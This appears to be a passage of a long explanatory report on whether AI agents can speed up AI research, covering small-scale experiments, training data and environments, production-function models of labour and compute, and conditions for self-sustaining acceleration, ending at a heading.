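In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that results from small models are often misleading because the models are badly tuned. They trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and used the results to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no reliable pattern. With 64 a pattern appeared, and with 256 it gave accurate predictions. The choice of settings matters less for larger models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best possible result, compared with 28.1%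 at 134 million.

Even hundreds of small runs can use little compute. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to a model's size, compute grows with the square of the size, so a model with an eighth of the parameters needs 1/64 of the compute. Lourie and colleagues used small runs to revisit where in a transformer to put the layers that keep its internal values in a stable range, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They made 1,535 runs at three sizes, which by their figures used about as much compute as 4.6 runs of a billion-parameter model. The experiments favoured the design the field had chosen.

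This is a measured success, but Lourie and colleagues already knew the answer to the question they tested. The comparison also took some judgement, because one way of extending the curves suggested that the losing design would eventually win at larger sizes, and predictions far beyond the tested sizes varied widely between samples. The researchers therefore also considered how hard each design was to tune, and gave more weight to comparisons near the sizes they had tested.

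Their result is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' result. A test at a single small size can miss a gain that grows with scale, while well-tuned tests at several sizes can show the growth. But the method works only for changes to the model. When the training data changes, two models with the same loss may have different abilities, so loss is no longer a reliable guide. This is a serious limitation because testing data mixtures was among the parts of Olmo 3's development that took the most experiments.

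Debugging and failed runs took almost 14% of the Moshi project's compute, according to its logs. By preventing them, an agent could make the compute budget go at most 1.16 times as far (1 / 0.86). López-Rauhut and colleagues recommend better debugging and earlier checks, but we can't tell from the logs how much of the 14% these would recover.

Choosing experiments better and stopping them earlier could save more, because 71% of Moshi's compute went to designing and tuning the model, including directions that Kyutai later dropped. If, for illustration, this halved that part, the same compute would support 1.55 times as much work. Most of the saving would have to come from a few big runs, since 13% of the runs used 89% of the compute.

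Stopping a run early also makes its final result harder to predict. Training usually ends with a phase in which the updates to the model get smaller and smaller, and a run stopped early can miss it. Lourie and colleagues found that including this phase cut the error of their predictions by 98%.

*Faster code.* OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels that run the company's models, which helped cut the cost of serving them by 20%. The same money therefore buys 25% more output. The model also ran hundreds of experiments on a small helper model that drafts tokens for the main one to check, which made text generation more than 15% more efficient.

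These savings apply to running finished models, and OpenAI does not report how they affected experiments. They should help with some experiments, because reinforcement learning also consists largely of generating text. Generating attempts used 87% of the energy in the later training of Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, so making generation 15% more efficient would reduce that training's energy use by about 11%. The gains may be smaller for pre-training, since AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for Gemini barely shortened the whole training run.

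Labs are likely to use any compute they save to run more experiments. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other models' work onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

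## Data and checkable feedback as limits

Training a model takes data as well as chips and time. Pre-training uses text. Later training uses examples of good answers and, for reasoning models and agents, tasks that a program can score. Developers call such a task, together with its setting, an environment. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), for example, a language model writes a task for a copy of a website, along with a program that checks the final state and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The check may be as simple as looking for the name of a certain apartment block. *TRACE* (2026) points out that developers can produce tasks in large numbers when software both generates and checks them.

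The tasks also have to be of the right difficulty. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing. With a success rate p and n attempts,

chance that a task teaches something = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that eight attempts at a task include both a success and a failure is 99% if the model solves the task half the time and 8% if it solves it 1% of the time. As a model improves, its old tasks become too easy and developers need new ones. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) described a shortage of useful environments as the limit on reinforcement learning at the time, though companies were adding them quickly.

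### How much past progress came from data

Forecasters often use "algorithmic progress" for the improvement that compute doesn't explain. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of this improvement comes from better data. His main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same design and training set-up as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 learned from a larger collection with a lot of synthetic maths and code aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge also cites spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. He says his argument rests on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. The Qwen3 comparison is also imperfect, because a larger dataset usually means more training compute.

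*Algorithmic progress in language models* seems to point the other way. Its statistical model allows both model size and training text to go further each year:

loss = A / (N·e^(a·t))^α + B / (D·e^(b·t))^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of text, t the time in years, and a and b the yearly gains in efficiency. By its central estimates, the text needed for a given loss halved about every nine months, while the model size needed would take nearly 12 years to halve. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as a reason to think that data will not become a bottleneck, since better algorithms would make the same data go further.

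But the statistical model has no measure of data quality. If a newer model learns as much from half the text, the reason may be a better algorithm or better text. The split is also very uncertain, because neither a nor b is statistically significant on its own. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress*, by one of the researchers behind the analysis, calls the analysis's result consistent with Millidge's view but weak evidence for it.

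Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to separate the two explanations. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a similar experiment. It combined seven open model recipes with seven public text collections, both from 2019 to 2025, and tested the models mostly on multiple-choice questions. At the largest compute budget, switching from 2019 to 2025 data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. The post's yearly rates imply that changing both made training about 15 times as efficient, well below the 44 times expected if the separate gains multiplied. The gains may overlap, or the measurements may be noisy.

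This supports Millidge for small-scale pre-training, but it is weaker evidence about frontier models. The models were tiny, and small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little room for useless text. Small runs also don't need the many design changes that keep very large training runs stable. The Pile, a collection that includes code, patents and medical papers, did worse than an older set of web pages, probably because the test questions were about ordinary English prose. The team also used no synthetic or expert-written data, which Millidge considers a major source of recent gains.

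Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments that most gains depend on scale, but they took their figure for data improvements from earlier literature, so the experiments do not settle how much better data contributes. Epoch AI thinks both data quality and scale matter. It notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

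If data drove much of past progress, better AI could speed up research more than the record of model designs suggests. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in the post on pre-training, observes that automated researchers could have found many of the improvements in text datasets by training models on different versions and comparing the results. But there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a fixed stock of web text.

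### Agents that choose and build training data

Selecting data is the easiest part of this work to automate. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, had agents choose 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train a model that answers questions about images. After ten rounds of feedback, the model trained on Claude Opus 4.7's selection had an average score of 33.7, compared with 33.3 for the best published selection method, 31.9 for random selection and 37.1 for training on the whole pool. The agents mostly adjusted proportions and length limits. They did better when they were required to cite and adapt a published method in every round, although just giving them the papers had not helped. Results kept improving up to 50 rounds, even with a fixed pool.

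Agents can also build new training data. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 16 hours and $500 of training compute each to improve a base model with 35 billion parameters. The agents could change the data and a few training settings.

| Test | Base model | Best agent's result | Worst agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | 12% | 46% | 33% |
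| Bug fixes in several programming languages | 7% | 22% | 5% |
| Harder software tasks (SWE-bench Pro) | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Competition maths | 30% | 53% | 33% |
| Work in a computer terminal | 1% | 20% | 6% |

Some of these gains are large, but they partly reflect distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one's output. Claude Opus 4.8 generated the worked solutions in every run. The final tests also reused the tasks that had guided the agents' choices.

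Meng and colleagues also tried the harder case, in which Kimi K2.6 built data to improve itself. All the versions it tested scored below the original's 33%. The best scored 22% and came from a single training step that changed almost nothing, so the set-up or chance may explain much of the gap.

Real training has to improve many skills at once. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find public datasets that would improve three base models in maths, code, finance, medicine and science together. Claude Opus 5 raised the average score on tests it never saw from about 37 to 39. GPT-5.6 Sol raised it by 0.6 points, and the third agent lowered it by 0.3. Maths scores had fallen by the last round in all nine pairings of agent and base model. Gains also depended on the agent software, ranging from 0.2 to 4.3 points for one model.

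Both studies report that agents often fail to build on feedback. In ParetoRSI-Gym, the best of five rounds came before the last in seven of the nine pairings. If the rounds differed only by luck, the best would come before the last four times out of five, or in about seven of nine pairings. The agents' later attempts were therefore probably neither better nor worse than their earlier ones. In RSIBench-Data, a later attempt beat the first in 14 of 24 runs, but a typical run had four or five attempts, so luck alone could produce that many. In one of the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 5 stayed below 15% on competition maths for eight attempts and then jumped to 55%.

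More reasoning seems to help with this work. When Meng and colleagues raised Sonnet 5's effort from high to maximum, the model it trained scored 52% on bug fixing, up from 35%. At maximum effort, Sonnet 5 made fewer attempts, but it built a training set three times as large and spent $402 on training instead of $182. Because there was only one run at each setting, the gain could come from the extra reasoning, the extra spending or luck.

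### Writing environments and checking them

Language models can write training environments quickly, but many of those environments do not work. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked, model-written web environments. Training on broken tasks penalises a model for failures caused by the environment. Checking the environments before training improved the trained models, though a single check by a language model missed many defects.

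Even a small number of environments can help when the checks work. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) used reinforcement learning on verified terminal tasks written by a model. It used 100 environments from each method it compared, and its own method raised a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate from 40.0% to 49.2% on one test and from 23.0% to 29.4% on another.

*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether agents could write tasks to the standard that data companies require. Each agent received an existing task and records of DeepSeek V4 Pro attempting it. The agent then had 45 minutes to write a new task that exposed the same habits and mistakes. DeepSeek had to solve the new task in one to four of six attempts, and the task could not be a disguised copy of the original or have a checker that ignored the answer.

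The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 0.18 out of 1. Difficulty was the main problem, since only 15–25% of the agents' tasks fell in the required difficulty range. Most of the tasks that were in range and had no serious defects exposed the intended behaviour. An agent can reason from the records about where a model goes wrong, but it has to run the model to find out how often the model will solve a new task. With three hours instead of 45 minutes, Kimi K3 scored 0.54, and its cost per usable task rose only from $11.88 to $12.62. A model that predicted difficulty better would need fewer of these trial runs.

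Across the agents, a usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, not counting the DeepSeek runs. Ten thousand tasks would cost roughly $50,000 to $280,000, which a large lab could easily afford. But the agents started from tasks for which someone had already defined a correct result, and a new field would not have such tasks.

Some environments can be built without a language model. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained capable search agents in fictional worlds generated entirely by rules. Every answer can be checked exactly and generating another task takes almost no compute, but the worlds lack the varied language of human writing.

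When a program cannot check an answer, another model can grade it. In *Autodata* (2026), an agent wrote questions with grading rubrics, and Kimi K2.6 used the rubrics to score a small model's answers during training. On a test made by the same agent, the small model's score rose from 0.366 to 0.632, compared with 0.500 after training on simpler synthetic data. Training on the agent's questions also produced the better score on a test made with the simpler method, so the gain was not limited to one style of question. In the study by Ebadian and colleagues, more reasoning effort helped models spot flawed experiments, so better reasoning should also make graders more reliable, though they can still reward wrong answers that look right.

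### What people and the world still supply

Labs pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions, example answers and the reasoning behind them. Models can produce many variations on this material, but Luo and colleagues point out that an expert still has to say what a correct result looks like. In pre-training too, model-written text can only partly replace human text. Its benefits level off sooner, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

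Developers get user feedback only when people use their models. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models lead to more economic activity, which generates more data and improves the models further. They expect such loops to be slower than those inside a lab. Other data takes a fixed time to collect, however well a model reasons. For example, a dataset of how patients are doing a year after treatment takes at least a year to collect.

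### The cost of checking

Reasoning models learn from feedback that a program can check, so they may improve faster at narrow, checkable skills than at broader ones. Research agents also depend on this feedback to find out whether their changes help. Luo and colleagues cite a survey of 1,250 papers on self-improving AI in which systems improved more when the checks on their work were stronger. The checks ranged from formal proofs, the strongest, to a model's opinion of its own work, the weakest.

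The effect on the speed of research depends on what a check costs. If proposing an idea costs c, checking it costs v and a share q of ideas work, then

cost per useful idea = (c + v) / q

Suppose one idea in ten works and each idea costs $100 to propose. If checking an idea costs $10, finding one that works costs $1,100 on average, and making proposals ten times cheaper cuts that to $200. If checking costs $1,000, making proposals ten times cheaper only cuts the total from $11,000 to $10,100. Doubling the share of ideas that work would halve the total in both cases, saving $550 with the $10 check and $5,500 with the $1,000 check, so better judgement saves the most money where checks are expensive.

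Some qualities are too slow and expensive to measure well on a routine basis. Suppose a lab wants a model that teaches so well that students still understand the subject a year later. No program can judge this from the text of a lesson, so the model has had little direct training in it. An agent looking for better teaching methods also lacks quick feedback, because each comparison takes a year and hundreds of students. If the lab instead quizzed students right after the lesson, the agent could test dozens of methods in a week. But it would tend to find methods that prepare students for the quiz, and the lab would still need the year-long trial to know whether their understanding lasted.

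## Economic models of research with people, AI and compute

Faster thinking saves little when checking the results still takes a lot of time or compute. A whole lab faces the same limit if its researchers and agents speed up but its supply of chips does not grow. How much the lab gains then depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists can quantify this trade-off with production functions.

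### Ten times the labour on the same chips

Let L be research labour, K experimental compute and R the pace of research, with all three equal to 1 today. L measures how fast everyone works rather than how many people there are, because ten times as many people would partly duplicate one another's work. The simplest common formula is the Cobb-Douglas function:

R = L^a · K^(1 − a)

The exponents are elasticities, so if labour rises by 1% and compute stays the same, research speeds up by a%. In Redwood Research's essay on Anthropic's survey, Ryan Greenblatt guesses 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Ten times the labour would then make research about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). Greenblatt also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give 2x and 5x.

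The Cobb-Douglas function has no ceiling, so with enough labour a lab could reach any pace on today's chips. Greenblatt trusts it only for changes of less than about 30-fold. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function allows for a ceiling:

R = [a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a and 1 − a are the weights of the two inputs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so more of one can make up for a lack of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the result.

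With equal weights and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

R = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/K)

Suppose a project spends half its time on people's work and half on runs. By Amdahl's law, ten times the labour gives a speedup of 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8x. Unlimited labour gives only 2x, because the runs still take half the original time.

| Elasticity of substitution (equal weights) | 2x labour | 10x labour | 100x labour | Unlimited labour |
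|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.33x | 1.8x | 1.98x | 2x |
| 0.83 | 1.40x | 2.8x | 6x | 32x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41x | 3.2x | 10x | No ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46x | 4.3x | 30x | No ceiling |

An elasticity of substitution of 0.83 corresponds to ρ = −0.2, which Forethought uses to show that a compute bottleneck can still allow a speed-up of about 30x. The maximum speed-up is 16 times as large at 0.83 as at 0.5.

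In the 2x column, every value of σ except zero gives nearly the same result, so a lab whose labour has only doubled can learn little about σ or about what would happen at 100x.

### From faster coding to faster research

The same formulas can describe a researcher's job, with coding and other work as the two inputs. Kwa used them to estimate the labour uplift from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding.

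| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The uplift barely changes whether coding and other work are complements or substitutes, because Kwa starts from the amount of code rather than the speed of writing it. If they are complements, researchers spend less time coding once it gets faster, so producing eight times as much code requires each hour of coding to become enormously more productive, which would free a lot of time for other work. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The estimate is this stable only because the increase in code happens to be close to eightfold. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code,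 the uplift fell to between 2.3x and 2.7x.

The formula for labour and compute then converts labour uplift into research speed. With Greenblatt's exponents, a 2.83x labour uplift makes research 1.77x as fast, and the 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported would make it about 2.15x as fast.

AI progress as a whole gains less again, because part of it comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to algorithms and one third to training compute, so 4x labour uplift gives

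2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75x

On these assumptions, doubling the pace of AI progress takes a labour uplift of about 5.3x. Greenblatt puts the figure in the AI Futures model at around 8x. Anthropic said it would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x if its survey figure of 4x is taken literally. Greenblatt doubts both the 4x figure and the need for so large an increase. Greenblatt guesses that labour uplift with Claude Mythos Preview is 1.55x, which by the same arithmetic makes AI progress about 1.18x as fast.

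### Do labour and compute replace each other?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute use and the price of compute.

The method relies on changing prices. A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will buy more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The size of this response reveals σ:

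ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using six times as much compute per employee, σ is about 2.6. Whitfill and Wu found a similar value (2.58), which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

They then changed one assumption. As released models get larger, a useful experiment may have to get larger too. In this version, the input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models:

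number of experiments = x · research compute / training compute

where x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the full size is enough, x is 1,000. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra labour without extra experiments would achieve nothing.

| Data | σ with compute as the input | σ with large experiments as the input |
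|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The results differ because the price of an operation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If computation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs grow a thousandfold, for example, one full-size experiment costs 100 times as much. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. This suggests that they were using compute to replace labour if compute was getting cheaper, but that they had to keep buying experiments if those were getting more expensive relative to wages.

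Both versions have serious problems. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell to just below 1, the value that separates substitutes from complements.

The version with large experiments depends on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments. Once the calculation controls for training compute, research compute has no variation left, and the estimate depends only on how staff numbers, which include people who do no research, moved with prices.

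Whitfill and Wu conclude that it is not obvious which version is right. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including both of them, still called the findings inconclusive. The disagreement is partly about how well small experiments predict large ones. Scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some of the most important gains appear only at large scale, while Lourie and colleagues showed that many small, well-tuned runs can sometimes predict them.

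### Experiments that could settle it

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that analysts have learned most of what they can from data like this. They propose three kinds of experiment: measuring how much progress comes from better data, testing whether algorithms that work in small runs also work in large ones, and giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets to see how much less they discover with fewer chips.

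Researchers have since made progress on the first two. The experiment that trained both old and new model designs on both old and new text found that newer text brought larger gains than newer designs, at least in tiny models. Gundlach and colleagues tested scaling, but only with models far smaller than frontier models. A full test would need a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

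The most direct way to measure σ is to assign compute budgets at random, and Cunningham and colleagues list this among the data they would like labs to collect. Because it would be expensive, they suggest using AI agents in place of human teams. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help measure the weights but reveal little about σ, because they would be almost the same for most values of σ. Asking about ten times the researchers would reveal more about σ, though managers have less experience to base an answer on.

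### When AI progress feeds itself

A production function gives the effect of one increase in labour, but if that increase leads to a better model, the model adds more labour. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Research effort is a single quantity that combines people, agents and experimental compute.

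Progress also makes further progress harder, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask when the loop is strong enough to overcome this. They call the result self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of people and chips stays fixed. The condition is

r · m · c > 1

The return to research, r, is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises for each 1% rise in research effort. It already allows for ideas getting harder to find. If both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

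The other two terms depend on a measure of capability. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The term m is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one ECI point higher. The term c relates algorithmic efficiency to ECI, with each doubling of efficiency adding c · ln 2 points.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, so

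r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

For c they use 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They have almost no direct evidence on m, but with the other two values the condition becomes

m > 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each ECI point must therefore add at least 15% to research effort. At the past rate, a year of progress triples algorithmic efficiency, which adds about seven ECI points. Seven 15% increases roughly triple research effort. Better models would then supply the growth in effort that has so far come mostly from hiring people and buying chips.

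### Nine percent against a threshold of fifteen

To see how close AI research is to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared two models 16 ECI points apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 is the newer model. They combined this gap with the 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview:

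ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

This is about 9% per point, well below 15%. The loop's strength would be 6.5 × ln 4 / 16, or about 0.56. Research effort would have had to grow almost twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

Even 9% is probably too high, because labour is only one input to research effort, and experimental compute does not grow when people work faster. With Greenblatt's exponents, 4x labour uplift raises research effort 2.15-fold, or about 5% per point. A reader's comment on Redwood Research's essay adds that if a team removes its tightest bottleneck, the next tightest limits its speed, so most employees could be four times as fast without the organisation speeding up nearly as much. The 4x figure is also self-reported, and Anthropic considers it too high.

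Another way of estimating m also gives reason for caution. Cunningham and colleagues suggest multiplying the value of one ECI point, measured in extra AI labour, by the share of research spending that goes to inference compute. They cite earlier work that implies a point is worth 15–30% more AI labour. At 30%, a lab would have to spend about half its research budget on running agents to reach the threshold, and at 15% even the whole budget would fall just short. But these estimates come from 2023, before reasoning models, and labs don't publish what they spend on agents.

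The threshold itself is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that differ widely. If research effort triples each year in every case, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3x | 1 | 15% |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% |

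With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration but 5% would not. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on a growth rate that researchers have not determined precisely.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. Suppose the first eight points raised uplift to 1.3x and the next eight raised it to 4x. The later points would then be worth 14% each, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think m is rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

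A loop below the threshold still speeds up research. If the terms stay constant, a loop of strength s multiplies the long-run growth that extra people and chips would produce by 1 / (1 − s). A strength of 0.56 gives a multiplier of about 2.3, and the lower estimate of 5% per point gives about 1.5. The threshold matters for whether progress would keep accelerating without more people and chips, but labs are adding both quickly.

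Another problem is that c comes from the effect of training compute. Using it for algorithms assumes that making an algorithm ten times as efficient raises capability as much as having ten times the chips. If many gains appear only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, better algorithms would raise capability less when compute stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which improving algorithms beyond what the available compute can use adds nothing. The loop would then stop until the lab bought more chips.

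### Spurts and ceilings

Agents can also accelerate one part of research without accelerating the rest. Cunningham and colleagues model this by splitting algorithmic efficiency into two components, A₁ and A₂, of which AI improves only A₂. If training needs two processes and their computing costs add up, overall efficiency A is

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose that each process uses half the compute at first, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Improving that process alone can never make training more than twice as efficient. After the tenfold gain, improving the process's efficiency, A₂, by another 1% raises overall efficiency by only 0.09%, compared with 0.5% at the start.

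Progress therefore comes in spurts. The loop may exceed its threshold while AI is improving an important component, but it weakens as that component stops mattering. Another spurt begins only when AI learns to improve the other component.

A component can also have its own limit on improvement. If a kernel uses half of a chip's capacity, optimisation can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve a lot.

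Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where checking is cheap, as in making finished models run faster, than in the basic design of models.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

A single capability score also combines two kinds of ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter for the rest of the economy. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency depends only on narrow capabilities.

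A lab's agents could thus keep getting better at making training cheaper while the models it sells improve at an ordinary pace. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid gains in software and mathematics and slower gains in fields where answers are hard to check. The acceleration could still spread if, for example, agents trying to raise benchmark scores discovered a way for models to learn from much less data, which would help with almost everything.

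The split also makes the ECI harder to use. Most benchmarks consist of checkable tasks like those reasoning models train on, so a rise of several points might reflect much better coding but little improvement in choosing research problems. The value of a point would then depend on which stage of research limits progress at the time.

### Doing more tasks or doing them more cheaply

Most of these models treat AI labour as a quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year students would do better AI research than the leading researcher Alec Radford. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the research output it produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

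A large increase in research capacity requires both AI that can do more of the tasks and enough chips to run more AI labour. Tadepalli's central estimate of the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61. At that value, if AI can do half of all tasks and people must do the rest, unlimited AI labour raises research capacity to at most about 5.9 times its original level. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the maximum is more than 360 times. But if a lab's chips can run only as much AI labour as its human staff provides, capacity can at most double, however many tasks the AI can do.

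Better reasoning can raise capability but lower efficiency. A model that thinks for longer may complete tasks it would otherwise fail, but it also uses more inference compute. Doing an already automated task better counts as an efficiency gain in Tadepalli's economic model, because Tadepalli treats quality and cost as interchangeable within a task.

Tadepalli tests whether each is improving fast enough for a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating with a fixed number of chips and staff. This requires a return above 1 for both. Efficiency has grown by about 2.5x a year and research labour by about 2.4x, and the ratio of their growth rates gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

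Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon and the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The return is 3.45 after removing the part of the trend that comes from more training compute.

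Efficiency therefore looks like the more likely bottleneck. Its return was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

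The capability estimate may be too high because METR's tasks have clear instructions. If time horizons grow more slowly on messy research problems, AI is taking over research tasks more slowly than the calculation implies.

The model also leaves out experimental compute, which biases the result towards an explosion. Ho and Whitfill show that if research follows a Cobb-Douglas function and compute stays fixed, the return has to be multiplied by the labour exponent, because only the labour input grows. Greenblatt's exponent would cut Tadepalli's efficiency return from 1.07 to about 0.6. Ho and Whitfill estimate a labour exponent of about one third from OpenAI's spending, which puts all their estimates of the return below 1.

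### The case for an explosion

Eth and Davidson assume AI has already automated all AI research, then ask whether software progress would keep accelerating. Tadepalli gives their range for the return as 1 to 4, and most of that range would support an explosion if labour were the only input. With compute fixed, the return would have to exceed 1.8 using Greenblatt's exponents, or about 3 using Ho and Whitfill's. The upper part of Eth and Davidson's range exceeds both thresholds.

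Davidson also answers the compute objection in Forethought's essay on bottlenecks, arguing that even if labour and compute are complements, the ceiling on the speed-up could be high enough for a large burst of progress before chips become the limit. A 30-fold speed-up, for instance, would fit 30 months of software progress at today's pace into one. But the same formula gives only a 2.8-fold speed-up for ten times the labour, so a lab might not get near a high ceiling soon.

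Accelerating progress is more likely if AI also increases the supply of chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a chance of about 50% that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress. It gives about 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology and about 80% for one in which it expands chip production. These figures are judgements, not calculations.

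*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research together. In the model, progress in one field helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity, or unlimited growth in finite time, within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this if AI took over the remaining tasks fast enough.

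Much of the disagreement with Cunningham and colleagues comes from different starting points. Davidson and colleagues begin their simulation with software research fully automated, while the 9% estimate describes labs in which people still do part of the work. The loop could therefore be weak today and become strong after full automation. Since the simulation assumes full automation, an explosion in it is not evidence that full automation is near. Chip production also adds delays, because a new chip factory takes years to build, whereas a lab can copy a better algorithm to all its machines at once.

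## Whether AI labs as a whole are moving faster

Measuring a whole lab's progress is a more direct test than using an economic model. If limits on compute or data cancelled every gain from faster coding, a lab's models would still improve at their old rate. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress.

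### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

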